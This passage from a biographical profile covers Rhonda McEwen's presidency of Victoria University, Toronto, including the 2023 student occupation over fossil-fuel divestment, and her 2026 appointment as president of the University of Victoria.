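McEwen left one year into her five-year term as dean to become president of Victoria University, Toronto, and Daniere returned to lead the office through the transition. In their farewell notice, *Congratulating UTM's Dean*, Gillespie and Regehr praised McEwen's "profound and positive impact" on the campus. The only initiatives they named were Black Table Talks and Visions of Science, a programme for young people from low-income or marginalised communities. The university had credited her with work on both before she became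 dean.

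## President of Victoria University, and the move to the University of Victoria

The presidency of Victoria University, Toronto, was more senior than McEwen's deanship but in one way narrower. As dean she had overseen every degree programme on the Mississauga campus, whereas the University of Toronto is responsible for most of what Victoria's undergraduates study.

### What Victoria University governs

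Victoria College is an undergraduate college within U of T's Faculty of Arts and Science. Its students earn U of T degrees, and the college also provides small first-year programmes, residences, scholarships and student services. Emmanuel College teaches theology to graduate students, with an interfaith focus. Victoria University has its own endowment, a pool of investments that helps fund both colleges.

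Like Victoria University, Trinity College and the University of St. Michael's College are federated with U of T and have separate endowments. U of T's October 2021 decision to sell its fossil-fuel investments did not bind any of the three.

Victoria's Board of Regents appoints the president and decides how to manage the endowment. The president is the senior executive officer and runs the academic and administrative side, according to *Vic University welcomes new president Dr. Rhonda McEwen* in The Strand, Victoria's student newspaper. A president can therefore press the board to sell an investment but cannot order the sale. In October 2022, McEwen told The Strand that she had less power over divestment than people thought (*An interview with Vic President Dr. Rhonda McEwen*).

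In daily life the two universities are harder to separate. Victoria has its own counsellors, but students with more serious needs go to U of T's services. McEwen also said in The Strand's *President McEwen on Mental Health, Fossil Fuel Divestment and other topics* that U of T owns much of the land. A judge's 2024 ruling on the pro-Palestinian encampment at U of T therefore also covered Victoria's grounds, although she expected her policies on protest to differ a little.

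### The 2022 appointment

McEwen succeeded William Robins, a scholar of medieval literature who had been president since 2015. The Strand dates his departure to October 2021, but Victoria University lists him as president until 2022, so he may have announced his departure that October. The job posting appeared in December and called for a "visionary and strategic leader" with a strong academic profile, executive ability and a commitment to students.

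John Field, who chaired the board's governance committee, led the search. In April 2022 the board named McEwen Victoria's 14th president, for a five-year term starting 1 July, according to Victoria University's *Dr. Rhonda McEwen Announced as New President and Vice-Chancellor*. She was an unusual choice for a university known for the humanities, and its first president to come from a technical field. She said the contrast was part of the job's appeal.

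Several accounts, including *She Who Dares, Wins* by Victoria's communications director (Szuster, 2023), call McEwen the first Black woman to lead a Canadian university. At her installation, McEwen made the narrower claim that she was the only Black woman then serving as a university president in Canada. The broader claim may well be true, but it also requires that no Black woman had held such a post before her.

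### Aims and results

McEwen inherited much of her plan from Robins and his colleagues, who had launched a Strategic Framework in 2021 that called for an inclusive community, an inspiring campus, outstanding courses and distinctive learning experiences. In her installation speech of 12 October 2022, which appears in Victoria University's *President and Vice-Chancellor Rhonda McEwen Speaks at Charter Day 2022*, she promised to turn the framework into a plan with clear deliverables, and to consult more and be more open. She also said the university would measure its results. Mental health was a priority, and she announced a research lab for emerging technology and the arts.

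By November 2023 McEwen had more concrete aims for the campus, including a new student learning centre, a single hub for student services and better access to old buildings. These came from a capital plan that predated her presidency, but Szuster writes that she had accelerated it and was expanding it to include affordable student housing. She also hoped to raise money for bursaries and bring the two colleges closer together.

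Her best-documented result was a counselling service that served both student health and the link between the colleges. Emmanuel College trains psychotherapists, who had been doing their placements elsewhere, in hospitals and places of worship. McEwen worked with the dean of students to let some of them counsel Victoria's students instead, under a certified supervisor. In autumn 2024 she told The Strand that a small pilot had gone so well that the service was now a regular part of what Victoria offered. It added to the three counsellors already there. The only evidence of its success is her own account, which did not include how many students used it or whether it shortened waits.

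Victoria also began keeping its residences open over the winter break, which helped international students. The research lab opened too, and McEwen met her postdoctoral researchers and graduate students there every week.

The building plans produced fewer visible results. When she left, Victoria University's *President Rhonda N. McEwen Accepts New Role* (2026) credited her with laying "the groundwork" for long-term infrastructure planning but named no building. The university's tribute to Robins later that month named two buildings, the renovated Birge Carnegie and the restored Victoria Chapel. If the learning centre or new housing had opened under McEwen, her farewell notice would surely have mentioned it. Four years is a short time to put up a large building, and she had warned in 2023 that the economic climate made construction difficult.

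The university also wrote that she had strengthened its finances through multi-year planning and by renegotiating "key agreements". It gave no figures and did not identify the agreements. McEwen has since said that she is known in Ontario for delivering financial stability, also without giving figures. Outsiders would need to compare several years of accounts to judge whether the claim is right.

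The farewell notice credits her with better reports to the board, a review of policies and new tools for using data in decisions. She also led Victoria's endorsement of the Scarborough Charter, a pledge by Canadian universities and colleges to fight anti-Black racism. But in autumn 2024, two years after her installation, she was still waiting for demographic data on Victoria's students. She wanted the data before deciding which groups were underrepresented.

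### The fossil-fuel dispute

Students had been asking Victoria to divest since at least 2018. That year the board's investment committee set up a group on environmental, social and governance questions. After U of T's decision in 2021, the board began a formal analysis of its holdings. It later created a divestment subcommittee, which gained a student member in 2022. McEwen arrived that July. In October she told The Strand that she found the students' own plan "rational" and that part of her job was to "keep the pressure on".

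The students objected to the delay and the secrecy. Two of the board's committees were supposed to report on divestment by February 2023, according to *Why Are We Here?*, the protesters' background paper, though one of their organisers gave the deadline as December 2022. The committees finished their reports but did not publish them, according to *Student occupation demanding Victoria University divest from fossil fuels reaches seventh day* (2023), an article in U of T's student newspaper, The Varsity. In February, members of the student group Climate Justice UofT interrupted a board meeting.

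The two sides also disagreed about the sum involved. The students put it at $17.5 million, or 3.5% of a $500 million endowment. McEwen told Canada's National Observer that the 3.5% applied only to pooled funds, in which outside managers invest many clients' money together. Victoria had about $250 million in these funds, so the sum would be $8.75 million, which fits the range of $6 million to $9 million she gave after the vote. Her figure is probably more accurate, as the students seem to have applied the 3.5% to the whole endowment. They may not have been at fault, since The Varsity attributes the larger figure to what McEwen had told them.

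McEwen's statement that Victoria had no direct fossil-fuel investments is harder to defend. The university owned a farm near Weyburn, Saskatchewan, with an active oil well, which a U of T alumna had left to it. By 2001, the well had produced an estimated $200,000 in revenue. The Varsity reports that the land and mineral rights were appraised at $4,165 in 2022. That seems too low for a farm with an oil well, and the accounts probably listed the value in thousands of dollars. At $4.2 million, the farm would have been worth about half as much as the fossil-fuel holdings in the pooled funds.

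McEwen had told students in November 2022 that getting rid of the well was a top priority, so she knew about it. She may have meant only that Victoria held no shares in oil companies. The university later described the farm as "direct exposure".

On the morning of 27 March 2023, dozens of students moved into Old Vic, the Victoria College building, with tents and sleeping bags. They had planned the occupation in two weeks, with the board's 13 April meeting in mind. By 1 April about 200 people had taken part, and at least 25 were sleeping there each night. They demanded full divestment within two years, annual progress reports, and town halls where students could take part in the process.

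McEwen visited briefly on 30 March and asked whether the protesters needed anything. Erin Mackey, their press contact, was disappointed that nobody from the administration had held a fuller discussion with them. The next week McEwen issued a statement supporting the protest but telling the students to obey fire and safety rules. The university asked them to remove tents that blocked exits and to leave at night.

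The students stayed, and one participant wrote in The Strand's *Vic’s divestment was a student win, but it wasn’t enough* that firefighters had visited several times without asking them to move anything. The same writer feared that the university would not let them back in if they left for the night. Some student leaders called McEwen inaccessible and evasive, according to a *Toronto Star* report cited in Tantalidou's *Dr. Rhonda McEwen announced as UVic's next president* (2026).

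On 13 April, the 18th day of the occupation, the board voted to divest from fossil fuels by 2030. Victoria was the first of the three federated institutions to do so, according to The Varsity's *Victoria University agrees to divest from fossil fuel companies by 2030* (2023). The motion covered funds with exposure to "direct fossil fuel producers", which presumably leaves out businesses such as pipelines. The students ended the occupation that evening and called the vote "a student win", but they still wanted full divestment by 2025. They also complained that the board had met online and shut out students and professors, although the Victoria University Act requires open meetings. The Varsity could not confirm this.

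In its statement, Victoria University presented the vote as the result of more than four years of analysis and did not mention the occupation. McEwen said in the same statement that the board's progress had encouraged her when she arrived, and she praised the students who had campaigned for years. In a July 2026 *Toronto Star* interview with Steve Paikin, she repeated that the board had been working on the issue before she came. Paikin, a journalist, was hardly a detached interviewer, because Victoria University had made him its chancellor.

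McEwen's account of the timing is sound. The board had begun its analysis in 2021, and the students timed their occupation to fit a meeting that was already scheduled. The 2030 deadline also matched U of T's, which suggests that the occupation had little effect on the terms. It may still have affected when the board acted, because the students considered the reports overdue and another postponement would have been embarrassing while they were camping in the foyer. The longer campaign probably mattered more than its last 18 days, since student pressure goes back to the year the board first took up the question.

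Victoria sold the Weyburn farm in September 2023, after talks with the donor's family. About 3% of the pooled funds still had some exposure at the end of that year, according to Victoria University, so the indirect holdings had barely shrunk. In April 2024 the board wrote the 2030 deadline into its investment policy. The university also promised to report on its progress every year, which partly meets the students' second demand.

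### Protest after 2023

By autumn 2024 the main campus dispute was about Israel and the Palestinians. McEwen told The Strand that she had protested as a student, but that protest creates "an us versus them" and makes it hard to talk. She thought many protesters had not realized how alienated other students felt.

McEwen preferred the example of a student who had challenged her at a town hall. In response, she set up a fund for intercultural initiatives, which brought a Palestinian Christian speaker to Victoria for a year. She also started separate groups where Jewish and Muslim students could talk among themselves. For security, she hired a campus safety lead with a background in community policing and brought in the firm that U of T used.

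Her advice works if administrators respond to questions, as she did at the town hall. The divestment campaigners said they had already spent years on emails, petitions and town halls, and had received only platitudes. Most of those years were before McEwen's presidency, but they explain why students might not want to rely on discussion alone.

### Outside roles

McEwen joined the boards of Holland Bloorview Kids Rehabilitation Hospital in Toronto in August 2022 and Autism Speaks Canada a year later, according to her CV. Both roles fit her research on disability. In April 2025 she joined the board of Universities Canada, through which university presidents lobby the federal government, and she chaired its education committee. She also co-chaired the Canada Caribbean Institute.

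In January 2025 the Royal Canadian Navy made her an honorary captain of HMCS York, its reserve unit in Toronto. Honorary captains promote the navy to the public and are not active members of the military.

### The move to the University of Victoria

Kevin Hall unexpectedly left the presidency of the University of Victoria (UVic) in the summer of 2025. Qwul'sih'yah'maht, also known as Robina Thomas, was acting president during the search for his successor, which took about a year. The search committee, which included members of the Board of Governors and the Senate as well as faculty, staff, students and alumni, recommended McEwen, and UVic announced her appointment on 2 June 2026. She became its ninth president and the first Black woman in the post, with a five-year term from 14 October.

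McEwen told Ron Fanfair that she "wasn't particularly looking" for a new job and that a visit in February had convinced her. She probably had some contact with UVic before then, because the CV UVic released with the announcement has a mid-January date in its file name. Her account is consistent with this if a recruiter approached her first, as other recruiters had over the years.

McEwen's main reason for moving to UVic was its research on climate, oceans and Indigenous scholarship, which she connected with her work on the Caribbean. She also liked Vancouver Island, which reminded her of Trinidad. In the University of Victoria's *Patience with purpose*, she said she planned to continue her research there and bring more climate expertise into it. She thinks a president who is too far from research and teaching may lose touch.

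The move ended her term at Victoria University, Toronto, a year early. Robins returned as interim president on 1 July 2026 while the board looked for a permanent successor, according to Victoria University's *William Robins Appointed Interim President and Vice-Chancellor* (2026). McEwen had also left her two previous five-year appointments early. Of the three posts, she held the one at Victoria longest, for four years. At UVic, Thomas retired on 30 June. Elizabeth Croft, the vice-president academic and provost, then served as acting president until McEwen took over, according to University of Victoria's *An update on interim leadership*.

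Finances featured prominently in McEwen's appointment. Marion Buller, UVic's chancellor, praised her "reputation for fiscal responsibility" in the University of Victoria's *Backgrounder* (2026). McEwen said that Canadian universities' finances were "tighter than they have ever been", and a fall in international enrolment has added to the strain. She proposed seeking new resources through partnerships with governments, businesses and community groups. She also expected more demand for short courses from people who want to change careers or improve their skills. The undergraduate students' society hoped to work with her on affordability and student wellbeing. She is less likely to face another fight over whether to divest, because by 2023 UVic had already made its own divestment pledge.

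There is little public record of her first weeks in office. The first regular board meeting of her presidency was due on 1 December 2026. The draft agenda, University of Victoria's *Board and Board Committee Meetings* (2026), lists a president's report, an enrolment analysis, and proposals to start an accelerated nursing degree and close several other programmes. Staff must have prepared much of this before she arrived, so it is weak evidence of her priorities. Her new job is much wider than her last, though, because UVic's board has to approve degree changes that U of T would handle for Victoria College's undergraduates.
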